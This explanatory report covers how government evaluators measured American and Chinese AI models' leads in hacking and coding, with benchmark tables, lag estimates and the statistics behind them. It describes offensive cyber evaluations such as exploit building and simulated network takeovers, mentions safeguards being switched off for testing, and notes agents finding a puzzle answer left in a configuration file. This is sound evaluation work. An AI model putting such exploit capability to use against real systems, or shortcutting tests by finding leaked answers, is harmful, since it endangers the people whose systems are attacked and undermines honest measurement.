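# AI Capability Leads in Hacking and Software Engineering, and Their Use in National Security Planning

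## What is a capability lead in hacking and coding?

A capability lead is the advantage that one artificial intelligence (AI) model, company or country holds over another on a defined set of tasks. The models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and code and can then produce both. Developers increasingly run them as agents, giving the model a goal and access to a computer. The model then types commands and reads the output until it finishes or uses up its budget. Such an agent can repair a fault in a program or use the fault to break in.

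Most public measurements of leads in hacking and coding come from two government bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates American and foreign models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, tests the most capable models for risks to national security and public safety. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the difference was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks.

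### Score gap and time lag

Two common measures of a lead are the score gap and the time lag. The score gap is the difference between two models' results on the same test at the same date. For example, if one model solves 60 out of 100 tasks and its rival solves 40, the gap is 20 percentage points. The time lag is the number of months between the release of a leading model and that of a rival that performs equally well.

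The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) identifies Opus 4.6 as the closest match in cyber ability. The American company Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so the lag is four months. By the time CAISI published its assessment in July, Anthropic had a stronger model on the market, Opus 4.8. The difference between GLM-5.2's and Opus 4.8's results on any one test is a score gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also measures lag by finding an earlier model with comparable results and counting the months between the two release dates.

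A lag in months does not show how much more the leading model can do. Suppose the leader's score rises from 40 to 80 in four months, and a follower then appears with a score of 40. The lag is four months and the gap is 40 points. If the leader had risen only from 40 to 45 in that time, the lag would be the same but the gap would be five points. A lag is also not a forecast by itself, since it measures how long a past level of performance took to reappear. AISI cautions that its own figure does not predict whether later rivals will reproduce the most recent jumps at the frontier.

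The size of a lead also depends on the tasks used to measure it. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2's overall ability, including science and mathematics, matches that of GPT-5.2, which the American company OpenAI released in December 2025. By CAISI's estimates, the Chinese model is about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

A score gap means little unless the testers treat both models alike. Results depend on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance, so CAISI controls the budget and the surrounding software across its tests. Results also depend on safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules that developers use to try to prevent misuse. Safeguards can lower a model's score without making it less capable, so CAISI ran the leading American models with their system-level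 safeguards switched off in its capability tests. A capability lead concerns what a model can do, which may be much more than its public version will do.

A capability lead is narrower than the "AI race" of political speech. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian complains that people debating AI in Washington lump the measured gap between models together with other supposed Chinese advantages, and mistake resources for useful capabilities. A country's engineers or power supply may help it build a better model later, but it doesn't have a capability lead until a model demonstrates one on a test.

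### Closed and open-weight models

Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, the many numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model only through a service the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Releasing only the weights does not make a model fully open source, a term that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* applies to models whose code, parameters and training data are all freely available.

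The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten filters or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public, because copies can circulate on private machines and refusal training is often easy to undo. But open weights also let a hospital or bank run the model on its own computers without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job and rely on it not to change, since no supplier can alter or retire its copy.

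In AISI's tests, the frontier models, those among the most capable at a given date, have consistently been closed, and most have been American. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading American companies have largely kept their most powerful models behind their own services, while Chinese developers have embraced open weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found no competitive American open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. So a comparison of the best American model with the best Chinese one is very often also a comparison of the best closed model with the best open-weight one.

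But the overlap is only common industry practice, and there are exceptions on both sides. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, is open-weight. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared between those dates, so it assessed a Chinese model that was still closed. A few weeks later, Z.ai withheld the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The pattern may weaken further. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, new Chinese licences require certain big companies to make a separate agreement with the developer, and Beijing has reportedly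 considered limiting foreigners' access to the strongest Chinese models.

The two comparisons are worth keeping separate because they bear on different worries. The American–Chinese comparison concerns what each country's developers can build, while the closed–open one concerns what anyone can obtain, including a criminal in a third country with no tie to any developer. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it from a public model-sharing site and running it on its own servers, and a malicious user could do the same. If an American company published the weights of its best model, the gap between closed and open-weight models would immediately shrink to almost nothing, but America's lead over China would remain, at least until Chinese developers had learned what they could from the weights.

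### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A gym door might have a keypad whose software compares each digit a member types with the stored code and opens the door unless it finds a wrong one. The programmer never considered that a visitor might press Enter without typing anything. The software would then find no wrong digit and open the door.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. For this keypad, it would be a few lines that send a single key press. A patch fixes the vulnerability, in this case by adding one line that rejects any entry shorter than four digits.

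Many software flaws only make a program fail. Someone who discovers that twenty quick key presses freeze a door's keypad, for example, is still locked out, and getting from that fault to an open door may take far more skill than finding it did. Patches protect only the systems that have installed them, and anyone who compares the old software with the new can see what changed and learn what to try on systems that have not been updated. Specialists call a flaw that already has a patch an N-day, and N-days remain useful to attackers for as long as updates are slow.

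Finding the keypad's flaw requires reading a program closely enough to predict how it will handle input its author never imagined. Programmers use much the same skill when they trace the cause of a fault or check a colleague's work before release. Writing the exploit is also programming, since the attacker drafts code, runs it, studies why it failed and tries again. When CAISI assessed Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2, it used "coding" to cover both software engineering and cyber tasks. AISI treats the ability to find flaws in code as dual-use because defenders need it to know what to repair.

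Z.ai offers some evidence that the skills also grow together. It reports in *GLM-5.3*, its page for the model of that name, that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after it has learned from its main body of text. Coding improved, and cyber ability developed faster than the company had expected. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it is the developer's own account and the result would look the same if the post-training had included many security exercises.

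The overlap between hacking and coding skill also has limits. Lee and Brumley (2026) argue in *ExploitBench* that crashing a program and taking full control of it are different capabilities, and that human specialists need different skills for each. A model could be excellent at repairing ordinary software and still get stuck in the later stages of an attack. Evaluators therefore use several tests that measure different abilities.

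### What the main tests require

The shortest tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, which hide a secret string of characters, the flag, inside deliberately vulnerable software. Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that the only way to obtain the flag is to find a flaw and run a working exploit against it, so a captured flag is proof of both. This holds only if the flag isn't exposed elsewhere. CAISI once found that agents had come across the answer to a puzzle from one set, Cybench, in a configuration file where someone had left it by accident. CAISI built its own set, CTF-Archive-Diamond, from 285 difficult puzzles on a platform developed by Arizona State University, and records the share that a model solves. AISI grades its own suite of 96 narrow cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from a technically minded novice to a specialist with more than ten years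 in the field.

ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley at Carnegie Mellon University, tests a model's ability to gain control through known flaws, but not its ability to find them. It contains 41 flaws, all in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8, the patch for the flaw and a short description of it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can.

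Lee and Brumley divide that process into 16 milestones on five levels. At the first level, the model gets the faulty lines to run. At the second, it makes the vulnerable copy misbehave where the repaired copy does not, usually by crashing it. At the third, it gains some control over memory inside the sandbox, the area in which V8 confines web code, and at the fourth it reaches memory outside the sandbox. At the fifth, it runs code of its choice, which amounts to taking over the program. Software checks every milestone automatically. For example, to confirm that an exploit can read forbidden memory, the grader plants a random secret there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The browser's normal defences stay on throughout. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit of the highest kind for a flaw of this sort, which gives some idea of the difficulty. CAISI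 reports the percentage of available milestones that a model reaches, so a model can get a middling score by causing many crashes without ever taking over the program.

Even a hard puzzle or a single browser flaw tests skills in isolation, but AISI notes that a real intrusion may chain dozens of steps across many machines. Evaluators therefore use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model attempts a multi-step attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate segments. The model starts with a foothold inside, and must explore the network and complete a chain of 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Results are usually given as the average number of steps completed over repeated attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models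 read and write). However, no defenders fight back, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI add that the network contains an intentional path for the attacker, which a real company would not knowingly provide.

The best-known test of software engineering is SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems reported on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and discuss their code. The model receives the code of a widely used program and one of these reports. It must find the cause and fix the code, and automatic checks then test whether the fix works. CAISI runs 489 of these tasks, from 12 projects. The reports and the human fixes are public, so a model may have been trained on them.

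PortBench, which CAISI built, avoids that difficulty because it is a held-out test, meaning that its tasks have not been published and models are unlikely to have trained on them. The model receives a working command-line tool, a small program that people operate by typing instructions, and must rewrite it in another programming language so that it behaves the same way. CAISI then runs the new version against checks that the model has not seen and reports the percentage it passes. The model has to write an entire program, whereas many of the repairs in SWE-bench Verified change only a few lines.

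## How large are the gaps that governments have measured?

In government tests between September 2025 and July 2026, the best American model usually led the newest Chinese one by 30 percentage points or more on cyber tasks. The gap was about as wide on PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a whole program, but only 7 to 14 points on SWE-bench Verified. On most science and mathematics tests it was under ten points. Estimates put the Chinese models of early and mid-2026 four to eight months behind. In August 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which more than doubled its predecessor's score for building exploits, although CAISI still placed it about four months behind.

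### The first comparisons, 2025

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. According to NIST, the gaps were largest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the strongest of the DeepSeek models. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* quotes a range of 20% to 80% from the summary of the full report.

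These percentages are ratios between two scores, and they hide how much the two fields differed. In December 2025 CAISI printed V3.1's results test by test, alongside those of a newer Chinese model. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%. That is 22% more tasks, but a score gap of only 12 points. On the Cybench puzzles, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1 solved 40.0%, so GPT-5 solved 84% more and the gap was 33.5 points. CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit publicly catalogued flaws, showed a gap of 30 points. Measured in points, then, the lead in cyber was more than twice the lead on this software test. (CAISI had also used a second software test, Breakpoint, which is not on the December list.)

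The best American model led V3.1 by about one point on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects, and by under eight on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In mathematics, the lead was 6 points on SMT 2025 and 14 on OTIS-AIME 2025. The OTIS-AIME lead is larger than the one on SWE-bench Verified in points but smaller as a ratio, because 14 points at that level of performance means only 18% more problems solved. The ranking of fields therefore depends partly on the measure and the tests chosen, though the cyber gap is the largest by either measure.

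The newer Chinese model was Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released on November 6, 2025. It cut the gap on CVE-Bench from 30 points to 16, but its 40.0% on Cybench was the same as V3.1's score, and it gained just over a point on SWE-bench Verified. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on SMT 2025. CAISI judged it only a modest improvement on V3.1. The leading American models in the table were the same as in September, and CAISI already called GPT-5 and Opus 4 older models, so these scores probably understate the gap with the American frontier in late 2025.

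### DeepSeek V4 Pro across five fields

In spring 2026, CAISI made the broadest comparison, running DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests in five fields. It committed to the list of tests beforehand so that it could not choose them by their results. The strongest American model in the comparison was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table gives both models' scores in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

| Field | Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Score gap |
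|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 71 | 39 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44 | 78 | 34 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 81 | 7 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 79 | 33 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74 | 79 | 5 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 96 | 6 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 100 | 3 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 99 | 3 |
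| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 96 | 0 |

Cyber again has the largest gap, though V4 Pro's score of 32% is partly an estimate because CAISI ran the model on a subset of the puzzles and inferred the rest statistically. The gap in abstract reasoning is more surprising. V4 Pro trailed by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, almost as much as on PortBench, even though the test requires neither hacking nor software engineering. Each of its visual puzzles shows the model a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the model must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

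The measured gap in software engineering depends heavily on the test. A planner who looked only at SWE-bench Verified would conclude that the Chinese model had nearly caught up, but its PortBench results suggest that it was far behind. The gap on SWE-bench Verified is about as small as the gaps in science. Both models score at least 96% on every mathematics test, which leaves almost no room for a difference.

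DeepSeek's own results implied a much smaller lag, with V4 Pro about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. CAISI found it comparable to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference came mainly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond.

DeepSeek became more competitive on cost after the first evaluation. In September 2025, NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. Cybernews identifies that model as the relatively small GPT-5-mini and notes that the report did not compare V3.1's cost with any other American model's. By the following spring, the cheapest comparable American model was GPT-5.4 mini, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less on five of the seven tests for which CAISI could compare costs. Depending on the test, V4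 Pro was between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive. CAISI counted only the tasks that both models had solved, so V4 Pro could not look cheap by giving up early.

### GLM-5.2 against restricted and public models

By July 2026, GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model that CAISI had tested. The American frontier had also advanced, with Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview in April. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, explain in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the company gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of trusted cyber defenders because the model could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. The next table compares the two models, using the scores that CAISI published on July 8.

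| Field | Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | ExploitBench | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 65.6 | 26.3 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.5 |
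| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 0.9 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 2.2 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.0 | −2.8 |

As with V4 Pro, the gaps are much larger on PortBench and the cyber tests than on the other tests. The Chinese model scored higher on SMT 2025, though the difference is within the margin of error. CAISI did not include ARC-AGI-2 this time, so the evidence for a large gap in abstract reasoning comes only from the V4 Pro evaluation.

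GLM-5.2 scored 39% on capture-the-flag puzzles, against an estimated 32% for V4 Pro, but the two models' PortBench scores were well within each other's margins of error. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

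The size of the gap depends heavily on which of the report's American models is compared with GLM-5.2. Few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.8 was on general release, and its gap with GLM-5.2 is smaller, at 17 points on ExploitBench, 19 on PortBench and 9 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which was also publicly available, is 31 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

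### Kimi K3: building exploits and attacking a network

Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. It was preliminary and narrower than the earlier ones because the way the model was available limited the tests they could run. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 reached 32.2% of the milestones, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The assessment did not name those American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

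The 44-point gap understates the difference at the highest milestone, which is taking full control of V8 by running code of the model's choice. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it on none. Kimi K3 could often make V8 misbehave, and it sometimes got further than that.

On the simulated company network "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

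Closed models finished "The Last Ones" before Kimi K3 did, and more reliably. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. That version of Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. By the time Kimi K3 was tested, four publicly released closed models had finished "The Last Ones", and UK AISI and CAISI give the best results as six and seven completions in ten. Because Kimi K3 has now finished the range once, the American lead on it is mostly in reliability. That lead still matters to an attacker who gets one chance, but less to one who can try repeatedly without being noticed.

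The two July reports give different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own assessment gave it 21.4%. The joint assessment rounds its score to 24%, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts it at 24.4%. CAISI's margin of error was 0.9 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A change in the test's set-up seems more likely, though the joint assessment gives no reason. Three points matter little next to a gap of 44, but they affect comparisons between Chinese models. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 points on the newer figure and by 11 on the older one.

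The American scores changed more. Mythos Preview had the highest ExploitBench score in the first report, at 57.2%, whereas the unnamed leaders in the second averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2's distance from the top grew from 36 points to 52 between the two reports, published 15 days apart, although GLM-5.2 itself did not change. The most likely cause is that the second report used stronger American models, but it does not name them, so outsiders cannot separate that effect from a difference in set-up.

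### The lag in months and the price of a run

In its July comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI used 70 of the 96 narrow tasks in its suite so that it could include older models, and it allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's internal tests had shown lags of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

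GLM-5.2 did less well on the cyber ranges. On "The Last Ones" it matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI combines the two results into its published estimate of four to seven months, and applies the same estimate to V4 Pro. That seems too low for V4 Pro on the cyber range, where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5. That Anthropic model was seven months older and was not at the frontier in cyber, so V4 Pro's lag on this task must have been longer than seven months.

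AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer of them. It is also hard to tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks the hacking skill for one step or has lost track of a long plan. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its set-up for them, which would make the true lag a little shorter.

The same comparison shows that open-weight models are much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a range attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. AISI estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro. Part of that difference buys nothing, because V4 Pro also got less far. But the saving remains on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

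| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model of similar ability | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

On tasks that both models could do, V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper than an American model of similar ability. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so users may pay a different price.

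### Gaps among American models

The American models differ so much that "the American lead" is sometimes the lead of a single company. In CAISI's July scores, Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points on ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2, the best Chinese model in the report, by 19. Without Mythos Preview, the American lead on that benchmark would have been little more than half as large.

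No American model led on every test. GPT-5.5 scored highest on CTF-Archive-Diamond, with 70.5% against 65.6% for Mythos Preview, although the margins of error overlap. The two were practically level on PortBench. Opus 4.8 trailed both models by at least 17 points on each of those tests but beat GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-bench Verified. Which company leads in "coding" can therefore depend on the test used.

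AISI's narrow tasks also show how fast frontier models improved. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. On the ranges, a later version of Mythos Preview soon did better than the version first tested. In AISI's view, such updates can change estimates of frontier capability even without a new model release.

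OpenAI's own models also differed widely in 2025. In CAISI's December scores, GPT-5 beat the company's open-weight gpt-oss by 24 points on Cybench, 23 on CVE-Bench and 20 on SWE-bench Verified. Gpt-oss was ahead of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench but behind it on the other two tests. Much of the American lead over China in that table was therefore also a lead of closed models over open-weight ones.

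### GLM-5.3

On September 17, 2026, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3. The Straits Times reports that NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Anthropic found an even smaller gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos in its tests.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body separate from Britain's AISI, followed with its own test on October 30. The institute used ExploitBench and scored each flaw out of 16. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points (52%), compared with 3.37 (21%) for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 (33%) for Opus 4.8. A freely downloadable Chinese model therefore scored higher than an American model that had been on public sale only months before.

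In the institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 had averaged only 0.61 points, well below its predecessor, because it submitted nothing to the automatic grader for 32 of the 41 flaws. The testers then changed how their software handled the model's earlier reasoning and explicitly turned on its reasoning mode, after which it submitted work for every flaw. The institute reran both Chinese models this way but used Opus 4.8's existing score, which may put the American model at some disadvantage. But even the 38% that CAISI had measured for Opus 4.8 in July is well below GLM-5.3's result.

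GLM-5.3 also improved at the most dangerous stages. It gained at least some control over memory on 31 flaws, against 19 for Opus 4.8 and 5 for GLM-5.2. It ran code of its choice on seven, and on an eighth it could control which instruction the program ran next. In July, Kimi K3 had not run its own code on any flaw, while the leading American models had done so on 20. GLM-5.3 is clearly behind those American models, although the two tests came from different institutions and may not have used the same settings.

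The 41 attempts with GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679 in total, or about $17 per flaw, and took about 74 hours of computing. The model used more tokens than either rival to reach the lowest of the five levels for the first time. But because its tokens were priced lower, getting that far cost $3.70 on average, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8.

日本時事新聞 also reports that GLM-5.3 scored about 9.8 out of 16 points (61%) in CAISI's ExploitBench test. CAISI's figure should be higher than the Japanese institute's because CAISI kept the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the institute made only one. Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's July report. Both results put GLM-5.3 near that level about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

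## How are test scores turned into a lead in months?

To estimate that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind, an evaluator needs an estimate of each model's ability and a record of when the leading models reached GLM-5.3's level. CAISI estimates ability by fitting a statistical model to its whole table of results. AISI compares models directly, without fitting a statistical model.

A simple average of test scores can mislead because few models have taken the same tests. CAISI's charts draw on older tests such as Cybench and CVE-Bench as well as its current ones, and a strong model that took only the hard tests could average less than a weak model that took only the easy ones. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found in simulations that simple averages can be badly wrong when many results are missing and the tasks differ widely in difficulty. The study did not test this on real results.

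### Ability and difficulty

CAISI's solution comes from item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students and individual tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

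The function σ turns any number into a probability. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

CAISI estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) from a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each task. It looks for the values that best reproduce those results. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high θ. The table can have gaps because a model's results on the tasks it attempted are enough to estimate its ability. CAISI can also compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. For the V4 Pro evaluation, it used 35 models and 16 tests.

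In that evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to each of its five fields, and to each test within a field. A test that is alone in its field therefore counts for a fifth of the total, and each test in a field with five tests counts for a twenty-fifth. If every task counted equally, the 285 puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond would carry more than nine times the weight of the 30 problems in OTIS-AIME 2025.

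### What 400 points mean

CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. An increase of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a given task by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model with an 80% chance has odds of 4.) Only differences between models are meaningful, because adding the same number to every model's ability and every task's difficulty wouldn't change the predicted chances of success.

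CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The difference is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. Each estimate has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the ratio is between 11 and 18.

How much difference this makes to the chance of success depends on the task:

| V4 Pro's chance | V4 Pro's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
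|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |

The same difference in ability produces a score gap of 51 percentage points on a fairly hard task but only nine on an easy one, so a narrow gap on an easy test is weak evidence that a rival has caught up.

Odds ratios calculated from the published test scores are smaller than 14. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, for example, scores of 71% and 32% give a ratio of about 5. This is partly because CAISI's figure is a compromise across all its fields, but mixing easy and hard tasks in a test would also lower the ratio. If V4 Pro had a 99% chance of solving each task in a third of a test, 50% in another third and 1% in the rest, it would score 50% overall. GPT-5.5, with odds 14 times higher on every task, would score about 69%, and the odds ratio from those two scores would be only about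 2.

### Finding the matching date

CAISI next plots each model's ability against its release date. In CAISI's July 2026 report, a frontier model is one with greater ability than every earlier model from the same country. CAISI draws a straight line through each country's frontier models, starting from the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support step-by-step reasoning. The lag is the horizontal distance on this chart from the rival back to the date when the leaders had the same ability.

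CAISI does not specify in its reports whether it measures that distance between the lines or to the nearest individual model. In practice it names a model, as when it matched V4 Pro with GPT-5. The resulting lag of eight months is also roughly the usual distance between the American and Chinese frontiers on the chart.

These figures also give a rough rate of progress for the American frontier. If GPT-5 was at about 800 points, like V4 Pro, the frontier gained about 460 points in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That is about 57 points a month, which raises the odds of solving a given task by roughly 40% every month. At this rate, the 28-point margin of error in V4 Pro's ability equals only half a month of progress. The choice of tests matters far more, since the tests DeepSeek reported implied a lag of two months instead of eight.

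AISI compares the release dates of models with matching scores, so it needs no ability scale. It used 70 narrow tasks: 18 for technically minded novices, 25 at apprentice level, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Expert tasks make up little more than a tenth of the average, so the average could hide a gap on them, but GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 at each level separately. The matches stayed the same when AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens for each. CAISI used different tasks and a different method and matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to the same American model, so the four-month figure looks fairly solid for tasks of this kind.

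Matching individual models restricts the lag to values that release dates allow, so a small difference in performance can change the measured lag by months. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An open-weight model released in June that falls just short of Opus 4.6 may therefore be recorded as seven months behind instead of four, unless a model released between those two is a closer match.

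Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. A model needs results from at least two tests in a field to receive a value for it, and the cyber index includes tests that the general index leaves out.

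The separate indices show where a model is relatively strong. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index does as well at mathematics as Epoch would expect of a model with a general index of 160. However, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method rescales every field to the level of the general index, so these scores cannot show that cyber ability is improving faster than mathematics. Comparing rates of improvement requires a unit that means the same thing in every field.

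### A wide gap with a short lag

A larger score gap can mean a shorter lead in months if scores in that field are rising faster. CAISI fitted one statistical model to the results from all fields and another to the cyber results alone. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only four in cyber, even though it trailed Mythos Preview by 26 and 36 points on the two cyber tests and almost matched it in mathematics.

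The best American models improved very quickly at hacking in the spring of 2026. In CAISI's tests, Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 46% of the puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond, and GPT-5.5, released in April, solved 71%. GLM-5.2 solved 39%, close to the February score but far below the April one.

All the leading models score 95% or more in mathematics, so a one-point deficit there could correspond to a lag of many months or none. The overall lag was longer than the cyber lag at least partly because of software engineering, where GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

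### Speed multiplied by lag

The size of a lead is roughly the leader's recent rate of progress multiplied by the lag. For cyber, this can be calculated from AISI's work on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

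In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the leading models was doubling every eight months. AISI called that figure an upper bound in its trends report, so the true doubling time could be shorter. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out.

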